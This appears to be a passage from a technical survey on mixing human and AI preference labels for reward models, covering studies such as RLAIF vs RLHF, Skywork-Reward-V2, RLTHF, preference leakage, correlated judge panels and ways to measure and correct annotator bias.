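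A model can also divide the work with people without showing them anything. Jain and colleagues accepted the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of people working alone. This combination was right on 89.3% of sentences, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone and 80.6% for human majorities. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the people saw evidence. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result. People also don't check the assistant's confident mistakes under this arrangement, and an AI judge may be quite confident when it prefers a detailed false answer.

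Hiding the suggestions on a random share of items would let a team measure anchoring during annotation. In a batch of 10,000 with suggestions hidden on a tenth, those 1,000 labels would give the unaided agreement rate to within about three percentage points, and the team could then use that rate in the formula for the share adopted. This would measure the pull on the other 9,000 labels but not reduce it. None of these experiments tests random hiding as a routine safeguard, although Schroeder and colleagues' comparison of separate groups uses the same principle.

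A test set that people label without AI protects the evaluation even if suggestions have shaped the training labels. The gap between GPT-4's 0.47 and 0.79 indicates how large an error this could prevent. The team would also need to stop annotators from using chatbots on the test set without saying so, and there is little evidence on how to do that. Xu and Malkin found no chatbot use among 50 Prolific workers asked to avoid AI, but they suspected so few workers in the comparison group of using chatbots that the difference could be due to chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers. Since a few people account for most of the chatbot use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend vetting workers on their record across many studies as well as checking individual answers.

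## Training reward models on a mixture of human and AI labels

Teams that combine human and AI labels must decide how many human labels they need and where to use them. In experiments, simply adding human labels to a large set of AI labels has brought little benefit. Mixtures have done much better when people label the pairs that AI annotators are likely to get wrong, or when the AI annotators are given human-labelled examples before they label.

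### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

A fair comparison of human and AI labels has to keep the pairs the same and change only the labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) did this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which compares reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, relabel pairs from existing datasets of human preferences, then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. They used each reward model to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model, and people judged the trained models' answers.

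In the table, "human verdict" for summaries and helpful replies is how often people preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. For harmless replies, it is the share of replies that people rated harmless, which was 64% for the starting model. Accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the reward model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred.

| Task | Human verdict, AI labels | Human verdict, human labels | Accuracy, AI labels | Accuracy, human labels |
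|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 71% | 73% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Helpful replies | 63% | 64% | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Harmless replies | 88% | 76% | 69.7% | 72.1% |

Human labels produced more accurate reward models than AI labels on every task, but the final models were not clearly better on any task. The differences on summaries and helpful replies could be due to chance, and AI labels led to a better final model on harmlessness. In another comparison, two reward models trained on AI labels for summaries had accuracies of 77.9% and 74.2%, yet 59% of the time people preferred the summaries produced using the less accurate one. Many studies of mixed labels rely on reward model accuracy, so the gains they report may not carry over to a chatbot trained with the reward model.

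Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on human and AI labels together. The resulting summaries beat the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that again could be due to chance. They suggested that a mixture might work better with far more AI labels than human ones, or by training on AI labels first and human labels later.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still cites this work as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at a much lower cost. Whether AI feedback does as well may depend on how well the AI annotator agrees with people. PaLM 2 Large matched 78% of human labels on summaries, but the sample included only pairs on which the human annotators were confident. In tests by Zou and colleagues, GPT-4o matched only about 66% of human labels on image pairs.

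### Why a few human labels cannot outvote a bias

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warn that mixing a few human labels into many AI labels does not generally correct the AI annotator's bias. An invented example shows why. Suppose that one answer in each pair is accurate and the other is more detailed but wrong. People pick the accurate answer 70% of the time, and an AI annotator picks it 30% of the time. If people supply a tenth of the labels, the accurate answer's share of wins in the training data is

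0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 30% = 34%

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the accurate answer then scores 0.66 below the other one, whereas with human labels alone it would score 0.85 above. Extra AI labels only make the wrong estimate more precise. The accurate answer would score higher only if people supplied more than half of the labels.

Xia and colleagues propose measuring the bias and subtracting it. They have the AI annotator label the human-labelled pairs as well, which shows how far its labels distort the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

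corrected loss = loss on the AI-labelled pairs − (loss on the human-labelled pairs with AI labels − loss on the same pairs with human labels)

In the example, the AI annotator's figure is 40 points too low on the shared pairs, so correcting for that error raises its 30% to 70%. A further weighting step accounts for cases where the answers in the two datasets came from different models. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, the reported results are better than those from plain mixing and close to those from using only human labels.

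The correction only helps if the AI annotator agrees with people fairly often. Suppose a team wants to estimate how often people prefer the longer answer, the true figure and the AI annotator's figure are both 50%, and AI labels are practically unlimited. With n human labels alone, the expected squared error is 0.25/n. With the correction it is d/n, where d is the share of pairs on which the person and the AI annotator disagree. At 90% agreement, 1,000 human labels with the correction are as accurate as 2,500 without it. At 80% they are as accurate as 1,250, and at 75% the correction makes no difference. Below 75%, it makes the estimate worse unless the team gives the AI labels less weight. Training a model is more complicated than estimating one percentage, but GPT-4o's 66% agreement on image pairs suggests that multimodal data would benefit less than text.

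### How Skywork's gold labels guide its silver labels

The company Skywork AI used human labels to find where a reward model fails and to show AI annotators how to judge. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million text preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. The pairs already had labels, most of them probably from AI models, and the team had to decide which labels to keep, reverse or discard.

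A *gold label* is one that a person has verified. Before the person sees a pair, a language model writes notes on it: the type of task, whether the choice is objective, how controversial it is, what a good answer needs, and how to judge this particular pair. Annotators can use search engines and other AI models, and must do so to check facts and run code respectively, but they may not leave the whole decision to a model. For many objective pairs, models mark each answer as correct or incorrect in advance. Gold labels are therefore open to anchoring too, even though Liu and colleagues count them as human annotation.

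A *silver label* comes from AI annotators that have seen similar gold-labelled pairs. The team collected both kinds over eight rounds, each with three steps:

1. Train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, find similar pairs in the pool of unchecked data. Their number, k, depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred.
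3. Have several AI annotators label the new pairs, after showing them up to eight similar gold examples. Each model judges a pair several times, and the team combines the verdicts within each model and then across models.

The retrieval rule is

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5; otherwise k = 8(1 − p), rounded up

If p is 0.7, the search returns three pairs (8 × 0.3 = 2.4, rounded up), and if p is 0.95, it returns one. When the reward model is barely right, with p just above 0.5, the search returns four pairs, half as many as when the model is wrong. Most new labels therefore go to the kinds of pair that the reward model handles badly. The search compares the conversations and the notes, not the answers, so it may find pairs on the same subject that don't involve the same mistake.

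About a million pairs went through these rounds. The team filtered the remaining tens of millions without human labelling, using the best reward model from the rounds and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair kept its existing label if the best reward model agreed with it, however narrowly. Otherwise, AI annotators chose the label, again with gold examples to guide them. Another check kept a pair only if the gold reward model agreed with its label and either the best reward model or the AI annotators did too. The process kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. For one experimental model, the team reversed labels in the discarded pool and trained on those pairs too.

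Fewer than 20 human annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than 0.5% of the 26 million pairs. Elsewhere the team says only that fewer than 500,000 pairs had full human verification, which would be under 2%.

When people checked random samples from the automatic stage, they agreed with 86% of the labels it had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. When two of Skywork's older reward models did the filtering, agreement was only 71% and 60%, respectively. If the 86% rate holds for all 26 million pairs, people would disagree with about 3.6 million labels, though they also disagree with each other's labels. Like SPA-VL's swap check, this filter can miss consistent biases.

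### What the human labels added

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the process and measured the effect on the reward model's average benchmark score. In one round, filtering new pairs with AI annotators alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be random variation. Human verification raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model, and showing the AI annotators similar gold examples brought a gain of 0.9 points.

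The team also ran all eight rounds without human guidance, using only AI annotators and a reward model as filters:

| Labels used | Disputed pairs left out | Disputed pairs reversed and added |
|---|---|---|
| Human-guided | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| AI only | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Training on the same data without any checks gave 72.2. The researchers report an advantage of 8 to 9 points from human guidance, but that applies to the version with reversed labels, and without reversal the advantage is 4.8 points. Reversing labels added 4 points with human guidance and almost nothing without it, presumably because the AI-only process was worse at recognising which labels were wrong.

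More data did not make up for poor labels. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model. A model trained on 290,000 checked pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large.

Another test changed what the human annotators had to work with. The same people labelled three comparable sets of pairs:

| Human annotators had | Average score | Gain |
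|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | — |
| Only the conversation and answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The AI-written notes as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the 0.4-point gain might not be real. People who read two answers and picked one added little measurable benefit on the benchmarks. Most of the benefit came from people working with search engines and AI models, so the experiment doesn't show how much the people contributed. Measuring that would require a version in which AI annotators had the same tools but no person made the decision.

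The team also relabelled gold pairs using different methods and measured how often the new labels matched the originals. AI annotators alone matched 75% on objective pairs and 63% on subjective ones. People without AI tools matched 81% and 76%, and AI annotators with human guidance and gold examples matched 93% and 84%. These results don't show that guided AI annotators are better than people, because the original gold labels came from people using AI tools, which favours methods that use the same tools. Liu and colleagues also don't say whether they excluded each pair from the gold examples used to label it.

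A stronger group of AI annotators might have narrowed the gap. When all the project's models voted together, they averaged 86.0 on the benchmarks, about the same as Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model (85.8). That group included newer models with web search, while the early rounds relied on older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers couldn't afford to label at scale with the strongest reasoning models of the time, and AI annotators have improved considerably since.

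### What the benchmarks can show

Skywork's best model, which includes the reversed pairs, averaged 88.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model. But many of the labels in these benchmarks come from models or automatic checks. In RMB, for example, GPT-4 rated the answers and people then verified the data. A reward model trained on AI labels can score well on such a benchmark partly because its preferences match GPT-4's. Other benchmarks, such as JudgeBench, test whether the reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one, which is fairer but doesn't measure taste.

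PPE Preference is a better test of what people prefer because its 16,000 labels are people's votes on chatbot answers. Skywork's best model matched 79.8% of them, compared with 75.7% for the group of AI annotators and 64.2% for the earlier open model. The improvement therefore includes closer agreement with people, not only with other AI models.

Whether human or AI labels look better can also depend on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on existing datasets, including 100,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and a version of UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. The human votes gave the better result on PPE Preference (69.4 against 64.4), which also uses votes from Chatbot Arena, but UltraFeedback gave the better average across all seven benchmarks (68.8 against 61.7). The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the labels are not the only possible reason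 for these differences.

The team also used its reward models to train chatbots. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for a version trained with an older Skywork reward model. AI judges grade the answers in those benchmarks, so human raters would still need to confirm the gain.

### How many human labels are enough

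In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) varied the number of human labels and tested whether it matters which pairs people label. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model learns from its labels. The researchers then rank the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores GPT-4o's preferred answer than the rejected one. A large positive gap suggests the label is right, while a large negative gap suggests a mistake, so the system reverses the label automatically. People label pairs from the uncertain region between these extremes, and the cycle repeats with a new reward model. Each human label appears several times in the training data so that the AI labels don't outweigh it.

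They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often models trained with DPO beat the starting model, according to Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Training labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
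| GPT-4o, with human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Both mixtures used human labels for 6% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 7% of the TL;DR pairs. Choosing those pairs at random brought only small gains, as expected when so few human labels are pooled with AI labels. Choosing them carefully did slightly better than using human labels for every pair. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the method's removal of noisy human labels, but the lead is only about two points and was measured by an AI judge.

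The researchers ran the cycle on only a quarter of the data, so the 6% of all pairs that people labelled was about 24% of the pairs in that quarter. The final reward model then labelled the whole dataset.

In a test with fixed settings, each round added human labels for 1% of the full dataset. On HH-RLHF, reward model accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.6% over four rounds, then by only 0.1 points in the fifth. On TL;DR, it rose from 74.7% to 83.3% over four rounds, then by 0.4 points in the fifth. Without human labels, five rounds of the same process added less than a point on either dataset. The levelling off at 4 to 5% human labels is not a general limit, since the reward models in the main experiment reached 89.6% on HH-RLHF and 88.0% on TL;DR with slightly more human labels and different settings.

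Those accuracies are surprisingly high for human preferences. The reward models that Lee and colleagues trained entirely on human labels reached 79.3% on summaries and 72 to 76% on dialogue, using data from the same collections. Better models might explain part of the difference, but RLTHF's reference labels were probably also more consistent than ordinary crowdworkers' labels. With noisier human labels, a team might need more than 6%.

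On tasks with a clearer definition, large numbers of AI labels can sometimes replace human ones. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes classifiers that detect hate speech on TikTok. With 3,800 labels from each source, classifiers trained on labels from the better of two AI annotators did as well as those trained on human labels, or slightly better. With 24,774 labels from that annotator, three of the four language models used as classifiers did better than with the 3,800 human labels, at a tenth of the labeling cost. Skywork saw no such benefit from adding unchecked preference pairs, perhaps because the pairs came from many sources with different standards.

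### Images, video and audio

All these training experiments used text. *MM-RLHF* (2025) introduces a preference dataset for multimodal models and explains that people labelled it because the models of the time seemed too weak at noticing fine visual detail and separating closely matched answers. The paper says that having people work with a reward model trained on the data should cut costs later. However, a model trained on human labels would not show that AI labels are worse, even if it performed very well. A direct test would need both kinds of label on the same image pairs, as Lee and colleagues did with text.

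The choice of pairs may matter as much as who labels them. Li and colleagues built a reward model without preference labels by training only a small final layer and keeping the rest of the model fixed. They find that what this layer learns to reward depends on the comparisons in its training data. A dataset with few detailed but false answers would therefore provide little training signal for penalising them.

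Skywork's retrieval rule could help find such pairs. If a reward model gave the accurate answer in the market-stall example a probability of only 0.2, the rule would return eight similar pairs for labelling, but AI annotators would still have to label them correctly. Gold examples can show an annotator that accuracy matters more than detail, but they probably won't help it see whether there are lemons on the stall. Human labels may remain necessary for pairs like these, even when the text-only results suggest that a small share is enough.

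## How an AI annotator's biases pass into trained models

An AI annotator that prefers detailed but false answers can teach another model to write them. How serious this is depends mostly on whether the annotator's errors are random or consistent.

### Random and consistent errors

Suppose an annotator flips a share f of its labels at random. An answer that people prefer with probability p then wins with probability

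p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

If p is 80% and f is 20%, the better answer wins 68% of the time. The Bradley-Terry gap between the two answers shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but the better answer still scores higher, as it does for any f below 50%. Random flips weaken the signal, but a team can compensate by collecting more labels.

Now suppose the annotator judges quality as people do but adds a bonus b to every answer with some feature, such as a bulleted list. When only answer A has the feature,

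P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + b)

A reward model that fits these labels perfectly adds b to the true score of every answer with the feature. The labels don't separate this bonus from quality, so more labels from the same annotator don't remove it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also describes the AI annotator's reward as the true reward plus a bias term, and warns that training will maximise both.

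*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls human feedback "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback "low-noise, high-bias". People are probably more biased than this suggests. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that human annotators may also mistake length for quality without noticing.

### How training enlarges a small bonus

Take two equally good answers, one of them in a style that earns a bonus of 0.5. The annotator picks that style 62% of the time, since sigmoid(0.5) = 0.62, which looks like a mild preference. But reinforcement learning and DPO usually aim for a high reward without moving too far from the starting model, and the best compromise is

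π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model writes answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting behaviour. The odds of the favoured style rise by a factor of exp(b/β). With β = 0.1, a common setting, this factor is exp(5), or about 148. A model that used the style in half of its answers before training would use it in about 99% of them afterwards.

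Adding some unbiased human labels helps less than one might expect. If people supply 20% of the labels and choose each style equally often, the favoured style wins

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 62.2% = 59.8%

of the comparisons. The learned bonus falls only to about 0.40, and the odds still rise about 53-fold. To keep the increase to a factor of two, people would have to supply about 86% of the labels.

A bonus can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that in the market-stall example people's preferences put the accurate answer 0.3 ahead, but the annotator gives the false answer a bonus of 0.5 for its detail, which puts it 0.2 ahead. With β = 0.1, training on people's preferences would divide the false answer's odds by about 20, while training on the annotator's labels would multiply them by about seven. Real judges may give larger bonuses. GPT-4o's results on image pairs in the study by Zou and colleagues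 correspond to a bonus of about 1.4 for the more informative answer, assuming that being right counts equally in both groups of pairs.

The calculations assume that the bonus is the same for every prompt, that the reward model learns it exactly, that training reaches the theoretical optimum, and that the model can change its style without changing the quality of its answers. Real training may stop well short of the optimum because developers limit the number of steps, and the reward model may only partly detect the feature. A larger β also weakens the effect. At β = 1, a bonus of 0.5 raises the odds by a factor of only 1.6.

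An AI judge's preferences can change a model quickly. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), an AI judge compared answers written by a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and DPO used the judge's labels directly, with β = 0.1. Training on 89 pairs took four and a half minutes of GPU time and eliminated the measured repetition, the fault the judges had cited most often. The preference against repetition was sensible, but training might pass on an unwanted preference just as quickly.

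Older work gives evidence that models pick up unwanted preferences from their training data. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and Goyal (2023) studied reinforcement learning in three settings and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. A reward that measured only length reproduced most of the improvement over the starting models. They attribute these results mainly to the reward models, which had learned length biases from the preference data.

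Formatting biases can spread in the same way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) compares answers by Gemma 2 and Llama 3 before and after DPO on labels from an ordinary reward model. After DPO, the answers were longer and had more bold text and paragraphs. The comparison uses a handful of example answers, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure its average size.

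### Preference leakage

A developer may miss such changes, or mistake them for progress, when testing a trained model with the same AI judge that shaped its training data. *Preference leakage* occurs when a judge gives inflated scores to a model trained on data from that judge or a related model.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured it with three models that served as both writers and judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. (A different group wrote *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*.) Each model answered 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers trained a separate copy of a "student" model on each set of answers, then had the judges compare the students. The student models were Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, in versions without earlier instruction training, because that training might have included text from other chatbots.

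For each student, the researchers compare the win rate from its own teacher with the average win rate from both judges:

excess = (win rate from own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

The preference leakage score is the average of the two students' excesses. In one test, GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 55.1%, and Gemini gave that student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure was 19.9% higher than the average of the two, 45.95%, so the student's excess was 19.9%. Gemini's student had an excess of 16.9%, which made the score 18.4%. When the two students are about equally good, the score is close to the difference in percentage points between the judges' win rates for the same student.

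The scores below are averages over two sets of test questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a later test.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
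| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Leakage is common in the table, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost none, perhaps because their students wrote in similar styles. The size of the effect also depends on the test. Rewording the judges' instructions raised the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%.

The score can't show which judge is biased. If the judges must name a winner, every extra win that GPT-4o gives its student is a loss for Gemini's student, so both halves of the score measure the same disagreement, and one strongly biased judge could produce all of it. The researchers also had three people compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Relative to the three people's majority vote, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama 3.3 least, though the margin of error is wide with only 100 questions.

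The judges did not seem to recognise their students' answers, and did about as well as guessing when asked to identify them. A small classifier trained to do this identified the right student 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Hiding the models' names is therefore not enough to prevent leakage.

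### Labels leak less than written answers

The students in these experiments trained on text that the teachers had written, whereas an AI annotator usually only chooses between answers. In a test closer to annotation, Li and colleagues first trained Mistral 7B on instruction data written by people, then had GPT-4o and Gemini label pairs of answers and trained Mistral on those labels with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for training on answers the teachers had written. Showing a model four examples of a teacher's answers, without any training, gave a score of −2.7%.

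This makes sense because a written answer contains its author's habits, while a label can only favour habits that already appear in one of the two answers. But the 5.2% comes from one student model and one pair of judges, and the scores on the two question sets differ (7.7% and 2.7%). The researchers don't report a significance test for either. A low leakage score also wouldn't prove that the labels were unbiased. If GPT-4o and Gemini both reward detailed but false answers, both students will learn to write them, and the judges will agree about which student is better.

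Li and colleagues replaced part of the teachers' answers with text by people or by a variety of other models, keeping the total at 30,000. The leakage score fell as the teachers' share fell, but there was no clear level below which leakage disappeared. Small students generally showed more leakage than large ones from the same family, possibly because they learn superficial features such as formatting more readily than content.

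### When a trained model labels the next round

If a developer uses a trained model to judge the data for its own next round of training, a bias can in theory compound. If each round continues from the previous model and the annotator's bonus stays at b, the odds of the favoured style rise by a factor of exp(nb/β) after n rounds. When b equals β, that factor is 2.7 after one round and 20 after three. If each round restarts from the original model, the factor stays at 2.7 unless the bonus grows.

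The bonus can grow when a model judges its own answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a system in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. Under the formula for the optimum with β = 1, this reward squares the odds between any two answers in each round. If the model starts by choosing one of two answers 60% of the time, that share rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, whether or not that answer is better.

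In early experiments with repeated rounds of training, answers became longer. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports this for a model that judged its own answers, although the experiment had only three rounds and the longer answers may have been better. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) explains that length can build up because long answers are preferred in one round, so the model writes longer ones in the next. In its data, the preferred answers averaged 1,031 characters more than the rejected ones. With a length penalty, they averaged 21 characters fewer.

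Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* and found that whether a trait grows depends on the training method. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or cynicism about people, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. When the new models simply imitated that output, the traits usually persisted or faded. In one series of 270 runs, the trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12.

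DPO produced different results. In each round, the researchers labelled the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. When they kept training the same model, some traits grew from round to round, in some runs to an extreme. When they restarted from the original model each time, the traits mostly stayed level or faded, and the one exception stopped growing after the second round. These results fit the formula above, but the experiment had no AI judge. The researchers assumed that users always prefer the newest model's answers, so the results don't show how strongly a real annotator's bias would build up.

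Li and colleagues found some evidence that a bias can pass through an extra generation of training almost intact, without growing. They trained a new Mistral student on answers written by an earlier Mistral student, so the new one never saw the original teacher's text. The leakage score was 19.3% when both generations used the same prompts and 22.3% when they used different ones, compared with 23.6% for direct training on the teacher's text.

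There is much less evidence for images, video and audio. *VL-GenRM* (2025) describes repeated rounds of reinforcement learning as underexplored for models that read images. In *DT2IT-MRM*, a multimodal reward model helps clean its own training data. Several reward models vote on each pair, and the system reverses the labels they disagree with most. The new reward model then filters the remaining pairs, the system retrains it on the result, and the cycle repeats. This could improve the labels or remove the examples that contradict the model's biases. No published test appears to measure how a multimodal annotator's bias changes from one round to the next.

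### Judges from other model families

Using an unrelated judge is a sensible defence against preference leakage. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as judges with two closely related models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9%. With more distantly related models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, it was 2.8%.

Judges from different developers can make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 text pairs from the benchmark RewardBench. Each was right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Across all six frontier models in the study, errors were about as strongly correlated between models from different developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

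Some of these shared errors may be errors in the benchmark, because accurate judges all appear wrong when a reference label is wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made mistakes on another 4% of pairs, the judges' apparent errors would already have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed their results for another panel of ten judges, made by giving each of five smaller models two kinds of prompt. But those judges were right only 63% of the time, so a few bad labels would affect their results much less.

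### Why panels keep shared biases

A panel of judges is less informative than its size suggests when the judges' errors are correlated. A standard estimate of the number of independent judges to which it is equivalent is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The ten judges made from five smaller models have a ρ of 0.21, which gives about 3.5 effective votes. However many judges join, the number can't exceed 1/ρ.

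*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human labels as the reference. The panel's nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

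Panels can still be worthwhile. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, estimates that its 21 judges provide only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel did better than any single judge. The judges' errors were more strongly correlated within model families (0.53) than between them (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding another version of the same model. With a panel, a team also doesn't need to know in advance which judge is best.

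However, if all the judges give the same style a bonus, a majority vote can make that bonus larger. Suppose nine judges each choose the favoured style 62% of the time and their choices are otherwise independent. The style then wins 78% of majority votes, and the learned bonus rises from 0.5 to about 1.26. The vote also magnifies real differences in quality, so the bias doesn't necessarily grow relative to quality, but training rewards both more strongly. Recording the share of votes instead of only the winner would keep the bonus at 0.5.

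### What consistency filters remove

A bias also grows when a team keeps only the pairs on which an annotator gives the same verdict twice. If the two verdicts vary independently, the favoured style's odds among the remaining pairs are the square of its original odds, so its share rises from 62% to 73% and the bonus doubles to 1.0. In the speech experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, such a filter kept 307 of 382 pairs. Like SPA-VL's swap check, this kind of filter usually leaves a preference for detail in place.

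Filtering existing labels against a second judge can make them less accurate. If the judge's errors are independent of the labels' errors, filtering improves the labels for a given kind of pair only when the judge is right on more than half of those pairs. In the study by Zou and colleagues, GPT-4o was right on only 26% of image pairs in which the more informative answer was wrong. If 70% of the existing labels on such pairs were correct and a team kept only those that matched GPT-4o's, just 45% of the remaining labels would be correct. A reward model trained on them would learn to prefer the wrong answer, and using it to filter the next round would remove still more of the correct labels.

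Hossain and colleagues tried ranking pairs with a rule that gives less weight to agreement between judges with similar errors. This helped in some artificial tests, but no single rule worked best in all of them. When they used a small set of trusted examples to choose a rule for each of eight other datasets, the result was an ordinary majority vote every time.

### Correcting the reward

If a team knows which feature earns an unfair bonus, it can subtract that bonus from the reward, as the length penalty in the bootstrapping experiment does. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* corrects the reward model's scores before the reward model labels the pairs. With this correction, Gemma 2's example answer went from five paragraphs to six and Llama 3's kept the same number, whereas both gained paragraphs with the ordinary reward model.

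Corrections don't always work, though. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports several tests of a correction on reward models whose developers had already tried to remove length bias. In one, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.37 to 0.44. In three others, it did not change significantly. A correction designed for one reward model may therefore leave another model's bias unchanged or increase it.

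*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects training pressure toward other biases. For instance, a model that can no longer gain reward by writing more words might still gain it by making more unsupported claims in the same number of words. A team that measures only length would miss this and consider the correction a success.

### Human audits

Human labels can reveal biases that AI judges share. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), eight frontier models and human annotators compared chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. When the advertisement had no label, people tended to prefer it late in the answer, but seven of the eight models preferred it after the answer. Training a chatbot on those models' preferences would probably move its advertisements to a place that people like less.

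After training on human preferences, a small model, Qwen3-8B, matched 55.8% of human choices on unlabelled advertisements, compared with 50.3% for the best of eight frontier judges. It also did significantly better than a majority vote of all eight. These rates are modest even for a task with three options, and the small model had the advantage of training on choices by the same project's annotators. Still, the result qualifies the advice in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers generally don't need to train their own judge unless the task involves a lot of private information.

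Li and colleagues also found that human labels help correct leakage. They tested GPT-4 on human-labelled pairs that included answers from models trained on GPT-4's output. Its mistakes favoured those models more often than their rivals, by 17.8 points. Telling GPT-4 to be impartial did not reduce this gap, which was then 18.3 points, and having it reason step by step reduced it to 15.6. Adjusting its verdicts based on its errors on similar held-out examples reduced the gap to 7.3.

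An audit should focus on features that might bias the annotator, because checking random labels mostly measures average agreement. To test for a preference for detail, a team could collect pairs in which one answer is clearly more detailed and have people and the AI annotator label them. If people chose the detailed answer half the time and the annotator chose it 62% of the time, about 250 pairs would usually be enough to detect the difference, even if the two sets of choices were otherwise unrelated. The team could then use these human labels to estimate the bias and correct for it, as Xia and colleagues propose, instead of just adding them to the training data.

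Small biases are much harder to find. An annotator with a bonus of 0.1 would choose the detailed answer 52.5% of the time, and detecting that would take about 6,300 pairs. With β = 0.1, that bonus could still multiply the odds of a detailed answer by 2.7. A team therefore also needs to compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's and have people check whether any added detail is true.
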